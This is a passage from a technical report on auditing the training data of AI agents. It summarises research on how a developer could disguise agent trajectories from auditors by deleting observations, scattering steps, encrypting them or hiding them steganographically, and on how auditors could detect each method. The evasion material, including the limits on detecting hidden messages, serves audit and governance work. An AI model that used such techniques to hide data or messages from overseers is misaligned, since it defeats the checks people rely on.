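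The figure of 1/8 applies to an agent that can't see the terminal's output. A trained model can see that output when it is in use, even if the developer deleted all output from the training text. Deletion removes practice in responding to output, but the model may already have had some of that practice in pre-training, from forum threads and debugging diaries. If it could already interpret each output correctly nine times out of ten, it would make all three choices correctly 73 per cent of the time.

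Mutual information measures dependence, not skill. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which an agent recovers lost work from a code repository. The agent lists the repository's recent history, finds that the missing version has the identifier 650dba4, and uses that identifier in a later command. Seven hexadecimal characters have about 268 million possible values, so the observation could supply as much as 28 bits of information. But the agent only has to copy the identifier, which any pretrained model can do. By contrast, choosing between two plausible repairs involves only one bit but may take real understanding.

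Deletion could therefore raise the training loss a lot without reducing the model's skill much, or raise it slightly while removing the most useful lesson. Training on unguessable identifiers might also do some harm, because under the gradient formula given earlier, a token to which the model gave low probability has a strong influence on training, and learning an identifier from one repository doesn't help with any other.

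### Training models to predict observations

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether developers should stop masking observations. They trained models on 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which observations made up about 45 per cent of the tokens. Some models learned to predict only the agent's actions, while others, trained with a method called ActObs, learned to predict the observations as well. Both groups read the same text and then went through the same reinforcement learning, which did not use observations as targets.

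The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. "Best of 16" counts a task as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

| Model and stage | Actions only, one attempt | ActObs, one attempt | Actions only, best of 16 | ActObs, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 4.5 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
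| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 9.2 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 12.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Learning to predict observations made little difference straight after SFT. After reinforcement learning, it helped the smaller model on both measures. The larger model became slightly less reliable on a single attempt but solved 24 tasks instead of 21 over 16 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on actions alone left a model worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before any agent training. They think this loss may partly explain why such models gain less from reinforcement learning. However, the developers of the open Nemotron mid-training recipe found that training on tool responses hurts.

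A steady mask doesn't rule out agent trajectories in the training data, since using ActObs on raw trajectories would produce one too. The results also suggest that observations matter mainly as context for the next action, at least until reinforcement learning begins. Observation masking keeps that context, so its small effect isn't evidence that deleting observations would be harmless.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' control experiments come closer to deletion because they removed the true replies. One paired the actions with observations from other trajectories, and the other replaced the observations with unrelated computer logs of the same length and format. Qwen3-8B solved 2.7 per cent of tasks on one attempt before this training, 3.7 per cent after training with the swapped observations, and 7.9 per cent after training with the unrelated logs. It also scored 7.9 per cent after training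 with the true observations under ActObs.

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the replacement logs served as context or only as something to predict, so the 7.9 per cent doesn't show how much a model can learn without the true replies. If the logs did replace the true replies as context, the model got about four-fifths of the usual gain from SFT on actions without seeing any true observations. Even then, the agent's own written thoughts stayed in the training data, and these often repeat what the terminal returned.

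The swapped observations seem to have taught the model to ignore its environment. After an error, it repeated the same command 76 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the model trained on actions alone and 43 per cent for the model trained with unrelated logs. Believable but false replies may do more damage than text plainly unrelated to the task. Deletion adds no false replies, so it might do less harm than swapping, but nobody has compared the two.

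### Learning to inspect

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested inspection masking while investigating why some agents' trajectories make better training data than others'. The researchers built Terminal-Lego, a system that turns questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into terminal tasks with automatic tests. Four models solved the same tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 8,100 successful trajectories from each of the four.

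The best agent turned out to be the worst teacher. Yang and colleagues explain this by how often each teacher looked at something before acting on it, which they measure with the *targeted observation ratio*:

TOR = (actions with an earlier inspection of a related path) / (all actions)

"Actions" here excludes inspection commands. An edit to `billing/invoice.py` counts as supported if the agent has already read that file, but not if it has read only an unrelated file.

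| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Targeted observation ratio | Qwen3-8B after training | Qwen3-32B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

All figures are percentages, and the scores are from Terminal-Bench 2.0. With only four teachers, the ratio could be a proxy for some other difference between them. But when the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect files thoroughly before changing anything, its ratio rose from 2.5 to 6.6 per cent, and the larger student's score rose by about four points, to 19.5.

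In the masking experiment, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2's trajectories and set the mask to 0 on every turn that contained only inspection commands, but left those turns and their results in the text. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 20.6 to 13.8, and Qwen3-8B's from 10.5 to 3.8. The untrained models scored 3.4 and 2.5 respectively, so the smaller model lost more than four-fifths of its gain from training, even though it could still read everything the teacher had seen.

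Part of the drop must be due to the model having less to learn from, since the mask cut the average number of turns it learned to predict from 7.3 to 4.4. A second experiment controlled for this by masking the same number of turns in different ways, leaving an average of 6.5. Masking inspections of files that the agent later acted on reduced Qwen3-32B's score to 17.2 in the paper's table, or 17.6 in its prose. Masking other inspections reduced it to 19.7, and masking inspections at random to 19.1. The differences are in the expected direction but small. The gap between 19.1 and 17.2 is about five successes over three runs of 89 tasks.

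Deleting the environment's replies is almost the opposite of inspection masking, which keeps the replies but removes practice in asking for them. A model trained on the bug-fix episode without its observations would still learn to run the tests first and then look for the function. If knowing what to inspect is a large part of agentic skill, as the drop in scores suggests, a model might still learn a good deal from trajectories without the replies.

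Yang and colleagues' results on failed episodes also suggest this. Qwen3-32B scored 16.1 after training on 2,500 failed trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful ones from Claude Opus 4.6. The failed episodes contained no correct final solution, so the model presumably learned from the way the agent worked. But they still contained all the observations, and Qwen3-8B gained very little from them, scoring 3.5.

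### Leaving tool responses out of reinforcement learning

*PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removes observations from text that a model reads, but only during one part of training. The method combines reinforcement learning with example trajectories from a stronger model. The model first attempts a task without help and receives a reward based on how well it did. The training program then places the stronger model's trajectory before the attempt and recalculates the probability of each token the model wrote. It uses these probabilities and the reward to update the model.

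The researchers removed one component at a time from the stronger model's trajectory and left the rest of the training unchanged. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on FTRL, a test of tool use over several turns, and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

| Example trajectory during reinforcement learning | FTRL | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 33.21 | 20.44 |
| Without tool calls | 31.11 | 16.31 |
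| Without reasoning | 26.12 | 17.89 |
| Without tool responses | 25.94 | 14.93 |
| No example trajectory | 30.18 | 19.38 |
| Model before training | 28.60 | 17.28 |

Removing the tool responses hurt performance the most on both tests. The model ended up worse than it had been before training, and worse than when it saw no example during the reinforcement-learning update. A trajectory without its observations can apparently mislead the model, perhaps because nothing before the later steps seems to explain them.

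The experiment differs from deletion because the model's own attempts contained real tool responses, as did the trajectories it learned to imitate in the SFT part of the method. Removing the reasoning did almost as much harm on FTRL, so some of the harm may come from breaking up the example in any way. The results give reason to expect some harm from deletion, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

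### Agents that cannot run code

*SWE-ZERO* is a collection of trajectories from agents that could read and edit files but could not run the program they were repairing. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues created it for *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) because setting up a working copy of each program is slow and often fails. They gave a large model more than 180,000 real software problems, told it not to run any code, and discarded the 35 per cent of attempts in which it tried to anyway. The final collection has 300,000 trajectories, two for each of the roughly 150,000 problems that still had usable attempts after further filtering. A second collection, *SWE-HERO*, contains about 13,000 trajectories from agents that could run code and tests.

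The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these collections, with the usual masking of observations, and measured the percentage of problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| SWE-ZERO only | 57.5 |
| SWE-HERO only | 55.7 |
| SWE-ZERO, then SWE-HERO | 62.2 |

A model can therefore become a capable software agent without training on any test results. The first two rows aren't directly comparable, because SWE-ZERO has more than twenty times as many trajectories. Ludwig and colleagues also measured how much running code helps a trained agent solve problems. The model trained on both collections solved 57.7 per cent of the problems when it could not run code, 4.5 percentage points less than when it could. Three larger models from other developers lost 10 to 15 points without the ability to run code.

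SWE-ZERO comes closest to testing deletion, but its trajectories still contain many observations, including file contents and search results. Under the same conditions, the agent in the bug-fix episode could still have found and read line 14. It would have lost only the failed test result, which showed 99.90 instead of 90.00.

The other, more important difference is that the agents in SWE-ZERO chose their actions without test results, so their trajectories contain all the information they had. When a developer deletes test results from an ordinary trajectory, the agent's later actions still depend on them. In terms of the formula, a deleted result may have a lot of mutual information with the agent's next action, while a result the agent never received has none. A model trained on SWE-ZERO therefore learns to work out a repair from the code, whereas a model trained on trajectories with deleted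 results would have to learn to guess what the tests had returned. The planning text used for AgentFounder is similar to SWE-ZERO in this respect, because nobody had carried out the plans and there were no replies to delete.

The two collections would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could delete the test results from SWE-HERO's trajectories, train a model on what was left, and compare it with one model trained on the complete trajectories and another trained on the same number of SWE-ZERO trajectories. They could then delete the file contents as well.

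SWE-ZERO also weakens one kind of evidence about where data came from. Agents that run code usually need a separate environment for each program. A rival project used 45,000 environments, while SWE-ZERO's agents all shared a simple one. An auditor who looked for large collections of test environments would miss a developer who worked this way, although SWE-ZERO's trajectories are easy to recognise.

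### Details that the text never supplied

With its observations deleted, the bug-fix episode contains only this:

- Task: One of the tests for this billing program fails. Find the fault and fix it.
- Run the tests: `pytest tests/test_invoice.py`
- Search for the function: `grep -rn -A 1 "def invoice_total" billing/`
- Change line 14 to `return subtotal * (1 - discount)` and run the tests again.

The task doesn't mention `invoice_total`, and nothing before the last step mentions line 14 or a variable called `subtotal`. The last step doesn't name the file it changes. A careful reader would realise that whoever wrote these commands had information missing from the page. A program could check for this at scale by listing the names, numbers and identifiers in each command and looking for them earlier in the document. An auditor could also use a language model to find details that are improbable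 given the preceding text. Neither method seems to have a published test on trajectories with the environment's replies removed.

False alarms would be common. In the complete episode, the first command names `tests/test_invoice.py`, which wasn't in the task, because the agent guessed or already knew where the tests were. Terminal-Lego's figures suggest this is normal. Even DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher that inspected most, had a targeted observation ratio of only 13.4 per cent, so it took the great majority of its actions without first inspecting a related path. The ratio counts inspection commands but not what they returned, so it doesn't directly measure unexplained details. But an auditor who flagged every action without visible support would flag nearly all agent data, complete or not, along with a lot of ordinary technical writing.

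Details that nobody could guess are better evidence. An agent might guess the name of a test file, but not the identifier 650dba4. In another of Zhang and colleagues' transcripts, an agent starts a program, the terminal returns the process number 2694, and the agent mentions "PID 2694" in its next written thought. If the terminal's reply were missing, the number would have no source. In the same thought, the agent writes that a log file is empty, which it could only have known by looking.

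Written thoughts like these make deletion less effective as a disguise and less damaging to training. If an agent begins each step by describing the last result, its descriptions preserve much of the deleted material. A model could still learn to choose a suitable action after reading a description, though it would also learn to describe results it hasn't seen. An auditor would see many remarks about output that is missing from the document.

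Inspection commands are another sign. In DeepSeek-V3.2's trajectories, about two-fifths of the turns only inspected. Someone writing a script for others to run has little reason to fill it with commands that only display files. But a person's saved command history looks much the same, because it usually records what the person typed and not what the computer returned. The pattern shows that someone or something was exploring, but not that it was an agent. A developer with hundreds of thousands of such documents would still have to explain where they came from.

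Many agent trajectories, including those in SWE-ZERO, concern public code with a recorded history, so an auditor could try to recover the missing observations by obtaining the right version and running the commands in order. If the search command in the bug-fix episode returned line 14 with its faulty formula, the next action would make sense, and p(a3 | x, a1, o1, a2, o2) would be much higher than p(a3 | x, a1, a2). A large increase at step after step would be strong evidence that the document once contained the replies. The method wouldn't work on private code, or on web pages that have changed since the agent read them.

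## Splitting one episode across many training samples

A developer can also disguise an episode by dividing it among many training samples, without deleting or rewording anything. Developers of long-running agents already split episodes for practical reasons, and their models learn well from pieces that include the task and the recent history. A developer who wanted to hide an episode might instead scatter its individual steps across the training data, without the task or the history. An auditor who read one of these samples would see only a fragment of technical text, but a model might not learn much from it either. No published experiment appears to have scattered steps this way and then measured a model's agentic skill.

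### Two ways to divide the bug-fix episode

| Round | Sample that carries its context | Scattered step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, then the command that runs the tests | The test command and its output: 3 passed, 1 failed, 99.90 instead of 90.00 |
| 2 | The task and the test output, then the search command | The search command and its output: lines 13 and 14 of `billing/invoice.py` |
| 3 | The task, a summary of the failed test and the search result, then the correction | The correction to line 14 and the output: 4 passed |

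Each sample in the middle column contains the information the agent had when it made its decision, so a model can learn why the decision made sense. In the right-hand column, every command appears with its own output, but the output that prompted the command is in a different sample. Moving the search result to another document makes the correction as hard to predict as deleting the result would.

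How much a model can still learn after the split depends on where the episode is cut. A model could learn quite a lot from a fragment that paired the search result with the correction that followed, even without the task, because the faulty formula on line 14 makes the correction almost obvious.

### Pieces that carry the task and recent history

An agent's episode often doesn't fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) trains a search agent that can reset its own context. A reset clears the conversation and rebuilds it from the instructions, the original question and the agent's saved notes. The paper also cuts its training episodes at the resets, so 3,173 trajectories with 509 resets become 3,682 samples. It calls this "a correctness requirement", because an uncut episode would train the model on a context that it never has in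 use.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, split episodes in which an agent tries to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. Each piece has the form

piece i = (p, round t(i), …, round t(i) + L − 1)

where p is a fixed opening that contains the task and what the agent read in the paper, t(i) is the round at which the piece starts, and L is the number of rounds in it. Each piece starts before the previous one ends, so that some rounds appear in both. With pieces of 200 rounds and an overlap of 50, for example, an episode of 700 rounds would become five pieces, and all five would open with the same task.

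Liu and colleagues collected thousands of these episodes from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and trained a model with 106 billion parameters on the pieces. Its average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 such papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. It also worked for longer, averaging 733 turns per task instead of 115. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the lower score comes from a model that had not trained on the long episodes. But it shows that a model can learn to keep working through a long task from samples that each contain only part of an episode.

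Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, went further and made one sample from every step. Their agents operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. For step t, the sample has the form

(g, V(t), H(t)) → a(t)

where g is the goal, V(t) contains up to three of the latest screenshots, H(t) is a written summary of older steps, and a(t) is the agent's reasoning and action, which the model learns to predict. An episode of 30 steps therefore produces 30 samples. The researchers turned 93,000 episodes into 3.1 million samples and shuffled them, so the model did not train on the steps of an episode in order.

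After training on these samples, UI-TARS 7B, a small model for computer use, solved 45.0 per cent of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, up from 26.3 per cent. Training the same model on AgentNet instead, a collection of 22,500 human demonstrations, lowered its score to between 8 and 10 per cent. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to longer episodes and a better match with the benchmark's applications. They did not compare their samples with undivided episodes, so the splitting may have contributed little to the gain. Even so, shuffled single steps can teach agentic skill when each one includes the goal and a usable history.

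A narrower context may sometimes even help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares learners that read a full record of reasoning with learners that solve each subtask in an isolated context. Isolation offered little advantage on familiar kinds of problem. On unfamiliar ones, it prevented errors that a learner with the full record could make by relying on details from outside the current subtask. But an isolated context still contains everything needed for its subtask, while a step separated from the rest of its episode does not.

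### What models learn from later steps

Splitting spreads the later steps of an episode over other samples, whereas truncation removes them. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured how much truncation hurts performance. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same 59,407 terminal trajectories four times, truncating them at a different length each time. Each model then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0, an earlier version of the benchmark described above.

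| Tokens kept per trajectory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after an error | Successes without an error | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 61 | 17 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 25 | 21.7 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 29 | 35.4 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 83 | 27 | 50.8 |

The models with the shortest training episodes struggled most with tasks that take many steps. No attempt to crack an archive's password succeeded at the two shorter cutoffs, while four of eight succeeded at 12,288 tokens and five of eight at 16,384. These attempts took around 30 turns on average. Another task was to repair the build of an old Fortran program, where the build has to fail before anyone can see what is wrong. Successes rose from two of eight at the shortest cutoff to seven of eight at the longest. On a third task, the model with the shortest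 episodes either identified the fault in its output but called it acceptable, or edited a later report instead of the corrupted file.

Longer training episodes also made models slower to stop. On a task involving the text editor Vim, the 8,192-token model succeeded five times and averaged 13 turns, while the 16,384-token model succeeded three times and averaged 23. Dang and colleagues point out that differences of one or two successes on a single task could be due to chance. The shorter cutoffs also gave the models less text to learn from, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the value of later steps from the value of more data.

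A developer may not need many complete episodes to teach persistence. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on the 8,192-token versions and then on about 19,600 of the longer ones. It succeeded 122 times, more than the model trained on all the long versions from the start. Using all the eligible long versions in the second stage gave 123 successes. A dataset made up mostly of short pieces could therefore produce a persistent agent, as long as a minority of samples covered the later parts of episodes.

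Scattering would probably do the most damage to those later stages. Dang and colleagues found that later actions were harder for a model to predict even with everything before them in context. However, 61 of the 78 successes at the shortest cutoff came after an error, so a model can learn a good deal about recovering from mistakes from fairly short stretches, as long as the mistake and the response appear together.

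### Hidden facts spread over many documents

A model might still learn from a scattered episode by combining information from separate samples. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old, on documents that each gave a small clue to a fact that none of them stated. One task replaced the names of five cities with labels like "City 50337", which stood for Paris. Each document gave the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

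The researchers trained the models on about 5,000 documents per city, then asked them direct questions with no clues in the prompt and no chance to write out reasoning. The other four tasks were similar but used coins, arithmetic functions and hidden values of 0 or 1.

| Task | Content of each document | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between two places | The identity of the hidden city | Named the right city 56 per cent of the time |
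| Coins | Results of coin tosses | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but its probabilities told a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | An input and an output of a named function | The formula | Wrote most of the simplest formulas correctly but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function name | Which two functions out of five had produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |
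| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several hidden values was odd or even | The hidden values | Gave the correct values a probability of 80 per cent on average |

GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than when it was trained on them. Scattering information across training samples therefore isn't always a handicap, at least for a model that can't write out its reasoning.

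The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, because those would require much more complex inferences. That judgement may be out of date, since GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a sharper limit. Researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. For example, to say where Ann's manager lives, the model might need one fact that names her manager and another that gives the manager's city. Without written reasoning, the model failed completely if it had learned the two facts from separate documents, but had some success if they had appeared in the same document or in the prompt. GPT-3.5 had managed a similar two-step inference in the Locations task, from a hidden city to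 the food people eat there, but it could have learned about the real country's food in pre-training.

A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), reports that models can also infer what behaviour their training is teaching them, and can use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples. Both are inferences about a fact or a trait, and neither requires a model to carry out a long task.

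### Why related facts need to appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that written reasoning helps models because most documents cover only a few closely related things. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France usually doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model can bridge the gap by first writing that the capital is Paris. If A affects C only through B, the calculation is

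P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model can make this calculation if it has seen A with B and B with C, even if it has never seen A with C.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which the training data shows only neighbours. They assume that training also pulls every prediction part of the way towards a uniform guess. Asked directly about two variables it has never seen together, the model can only answer 1/k, where k is the number of possible values. If it works through the variables in between, its answer is

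λP + (1 − λ)/k

where P is the true probability and λ is between 0 and 1. This is closer to the truth whenever P differs from 1/k. With two possible values, a true probability of 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the direct answer is 0.5 and the step-by-step answer is 0.7.

The researchers then trained small language models on data from artificial networks of 100 variables. When each sample grouped variables that influenced one another, intermediate steps made predictions much more accurate for pairs of variables not seen together in training. When the groups followed the structure of an unrelated network, the models' predictions moved towards the overall frequency of each value, and intermediate steps did not reliably help.

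In an agent episode, an observation and the action it prompts are closely related. A trained agent also doesn't have to get from the task to the final repair in one step, because the terminal returns a real result after every command. Overlapping pieces that keep observations and actions together may therefore be enough for many tasks. Fragments that separate them are more like the badly grouped samples. A model trained on them would probably learn which commands are common and what they print, but not when to use each one.

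### Inferring a fact and learning to act

Every document about a hidden city is evidence for the same fixed answer, so the documents can come in any order, and errors in individual distances tend to cancel out. The correction to line 14, by contrast, appears only once and was right because of the particular code the agent was working on, so thousands of fragments from other programs would not help a model work out what was wrong with this one.

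However, an agent needs a general method for choosing an action after reading a history, not a reconstruction of the billing episode. That method is a kind of hidden function with histories as inputs and actions as outputs. Each of Jung and colleagues' samples contains a reasonably full history and the matching action, whereas a scattered step contains the action but lacks most of the history. Even in the Functions task, where the input was always complete and only a single whole number, GPT-3.5 failed on some short formulas.

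Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. Naming a city takes one answer, but a long task might take 30 choices, and an agent that makes each one correctly 95 per cent of the time has only a 21 per cent chance of getting all 30 right. Agents can recover from some mistakes, but a model probably has to see mistakes together with what the agent did next to learn how to recover.

These differences suggest that a model would gain much less agentic skill from scattered steps than from pieces that keep their context. This is least certain for fragments that pair an observation with the next action, since they preserve part of what a model needs.

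### Recognising and linking the pieces

Pieces that carry their context are easy to recognise. A single sample from Jung and colleagues' method contains a goal, screenshots, a numbered list of earlier steps and a mouse or keyboard command. The method also produced about 33 samples per episode, so an auditor who reads at random is more likely to find one.

Such samples are also easy to group by episode. Two neighbouring samples from the same episode have the same goal and usually share two screenshots, while neighbouring KLong-style pieces repeat the opening and several rounds word for word. An ordinary duplicate search would find these matches even after shuffling. Splitting an episode isn't in itself a sign of concealment, but under a tool-only rule the content of the pieces alone would show a violation.

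A scattered step could pass for part of a software manual or a forum post. To show that it came from a longer episode, an auditor would have to find the other steps. Search engines commonly give more weight to rare words than to common ones, and an auditor could score the connection between two documents in the same way:

S(d, e) = Σ log₂( N / n(s) )

The sum is over the names, numbers and error messages s that documents d and e share, N is the number of documents in the dataset, and n(s) is the number that contain s. If `invoice_total` occurred in 1,000 documents out of a billion, it would add about 20 bits to the score, while `README.md` would add fewer than seven if it occurred in ten million. A dataset of that size has 5 × 10^17 pairs of documents, which is too many to compare, but an auditor could index the rare strings and compare only documents that share some of them.

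In the bug-fix episode, `invoice_total` links the test output to the search result. The link between the search result and the correction is weaker, because they share only the line number and the variable names `subtotal` and `discount`, which are common in billing software. Longer episodes would usually provide more links. If several fragments contained edits to the same file, an auditor could also work out their order by applying the edits one after another, much as Peng and colleagues did to compute the answers to their State Tracking questions.

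Linking fragments by shared names alone would cause many false alarms, because an ordinary software project also produces source files, bug reports and release notes that mention the same functions. A stronger test would put the suspected fragments in order and look for the same gap in predictability as in a complete episode. For instance, it could compare p(a3 | o2) with the probability of a3 after other text from the same project. Any linking method would be less reliable if the developer had also reworded the fragments. No published work appears to have tested such a method on agent episodes.

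*Connecting the Dots* suggests that recurring labels could also help a model store what it learns. The hidden cities and most of the functions in its experiments had labels that recurred across documents, and results were poor in the task without function names. If models do rely on such labels to combine scattered information, the same labels would help an auditor link the fragments.

An auditor with access to the trained model could work backwards from its behaviour to the data. Influence functions estimate how much each training document affected a given prediction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used them to study how language models learn 15 points of grammar from sentences that don't directly demonstrate them. For each point, the researchers set aside the direct examples, picked out the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and retrained the model without those sentences.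 For every point of grammar and in all five models, accuracy fell more than when they removed a matched random group. An auditor could similarly look for the documents that most affected a model's choice of its next command, then check whether they shared names and errors. This might work less well for agent episodes, because evidence about a point of grammar occurs in a huge number of sentences, while a particular step of an episode may occur only once.

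## Private encodings and hidden signals in training data

A developer could also keep a trajectory whole and encode it, so that an auditor who opens the file can't tell what it records. Encoded data could take several forms:

- *Unreadable text* looks like noise. Compressed and enciphered files are examples.
- *Hidden messages* sit inside text that reads normally, such as a restaurant review whose choice of words also stands for a list of commands. Hiding messages this way is called steganography.
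- *Subliminal signals* are statistical traces that a model leaves in the text it generates. Nobody writes them on purpose, but a second model that trains on the text can pick up some of the first model's traits.

No published experiment appears to have encoded agent trajectories in any of these ways and then measured how well a model trained on the encoded data worked as an agent. The evidence comes from research on compression and on how models influence one another.

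### Why strong encoding prevents learning

A language model learns by finding regularities. For example, "failed" is much more likely than "giraffe" after "3 passed, 1". A strong code hides a text by removing such patterns. If an encoded file uses 256 tokens, and each is equally likely whatever came before it, no model without the key can achieve an average loss below ln 256, or about 5.55.

A weak code, by contrast, is easy to break. If a code always replaced each word with the same code word, it would preserve every pattern in the original, and a model trained from scratch could learn from it about as well as from plain text. But an auditor could break it by counting how often each symbol occurs, as codebreakers have done with such ciphers for centuries. A useful disguise would need an encoding regular enough for a model to learn from but not so regular that an auditor could break it.

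### Training on compressed text

The best evidence on this conflict comes from *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), which tested whether models could train directly on compressed text. The aim was to let models process more text for the same amount of computation, not to hide anything. A small language model predicted each character of a web page, and a compression method called arithmetic coding used those predictions to compress the text.

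Arithmetic coding turns a text into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose a language has only two letters, and the model always gives A a probability of 3/4 and B a probability of 1/4. The letter A gets the range from 0 to 0.75, and B gets the rest. To encode "AB", the program divides A's range in the same proportions, so B gets the top quarter, from 0.5625 to 0.75. It then finds the shortest binary string whose range fits inside this one. The string 101 covers the numbers from 0.625 to 0.75, so "AB" becomes 101. The more likely text "AA" becomes just 0. In general, a text with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, which is close to the best any method can do.

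Good compression removes everything predictable, so the output looks random. The researchers split the compressed output into tokens and trained models with up to 2 billion parameters on 26 billion of these tokens. Models of every size learned only to give each token the same probability.

The models failed even when the researchers replaced the small language model with a fixed table of character frequencies, which left a lot of structure in the text. This suggests that the coding procedure itself was the obstacle. To decode a token, a model must track a precise numerical range that depends on everything before it, and one different word near the start can change all the tokens that follow. In a separate test, seeing the compressed version of a text barely improved a model's predictions. It predicted 76.98 per cent of the characters correctly, compared with 76.86 per cent for a model that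 saw only the preceding characters.

The researchers then weakened the encoding with a method called Equal-Info Windows. It restarts both the coding and the small model's predictions after a fixed number of bits, so each short block can be decoded on its own.

| Encoding | Compression ratio | What models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 5.49 | Nothing beyond equal probabilities |
| Arithmetic coding with fixed character frequencies | 1.73 | Nothing beyond equal probabilities |
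| Restarted every 128 bits | 4.61 | Almost nothing |
| Restarted every 16 bits | 2.66 | More than models trained on uncompressed characters, at most sizes |
| gzip, a common file format | 2.23 | Something, but less than the small model used for compression already knew |

Restarting every 16 bits made the text learnable but halved the compression. The resulting models still predicted text slightly worse than models of the same size trained on ordinary tokens. The best 2-billion-parameter model needed 0.94 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 0.87 for the conventional model.

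A developer who encoded trajectories strongly would therefore probably teach the model nothing, at least if the model had to work out the code by itself. The models tested were small by current standards, but the results showed no sign that a larger one would suddenly succeed. Counting tokens would have revealed very little about the learnable version, because they were almost equally common. But the experiment suggests that an auditor could train a small model on a sample of the unreadable data and check whether its loss fell below the level of pure guessing. If it did, the data would contain something a model could learn. A negative result would be less informative, because a larger model might succeed, or the developer's model might already know the code.

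A model that learned a skill from encoded trajectories would still have to use it on ordinary text, because a real terminal returns readable output. The developer would probably need some training examples that connect the encoding to plain language, and an auditor could look for them.

### The theoretical limit on detecting hidden messages

Text with a hidden message poses a harder problem, because it can look entirely normal. Let P(t) be the probability that an innocent source produces a text t, and Q(t) the probability of the same text from a source that hides messages. The usual measure of how far the two differ is

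D = Σ Q(t) · ln( Q(t) / P(t) )

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Steganography is perfectly secure when D = 0, which happens only if the two sources produce every text with the same probability. In that case, no statistical test of the text can do better than guessing, however much computing power the auditor has.

Imperfect hiding becomes easier to detect as the amount of text grows. If an auditor examines n independent documents, the detection rate of any test can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most √(nD/2). With D = 0.0001, the gap is at most 7 percentage points for 100 documents but could be as much as 71 points for 10,000. A real auditor would probably do worse than these limits, partly because nobody knows the exact probabilities of human writing.

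Perfect security would also prevent the developer's own training program from learning from the hidden trajectories unless it could decode the text. Training is a computation on the text, just like an auditor's test. If a dataset with hidden trajectories follows exactly the same probability distribution as an innocent one, a model trained on it without decoding will on average turn out the same as one trained on the innocent dataset.

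The decoder could be in the training code, which would turn the text back into trajectories before the model trained on it. The declared data would then differ from what the model trained on, and an auditor could discover this by inspecting the code or by replay. Alternatively, the model itself could decode the text. It would have to learn to do this from other documents in the declared data or in earlier training, so an auditor would also need the records of any existing model that the developer started from.

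This argument is weaker when the hiding is good but not perfect. A large training run uses far more computation than an audit, so the model might learn a pattern too faint for the auditor's tests to detect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text in which a reader would see no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told one of two copies of the same model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

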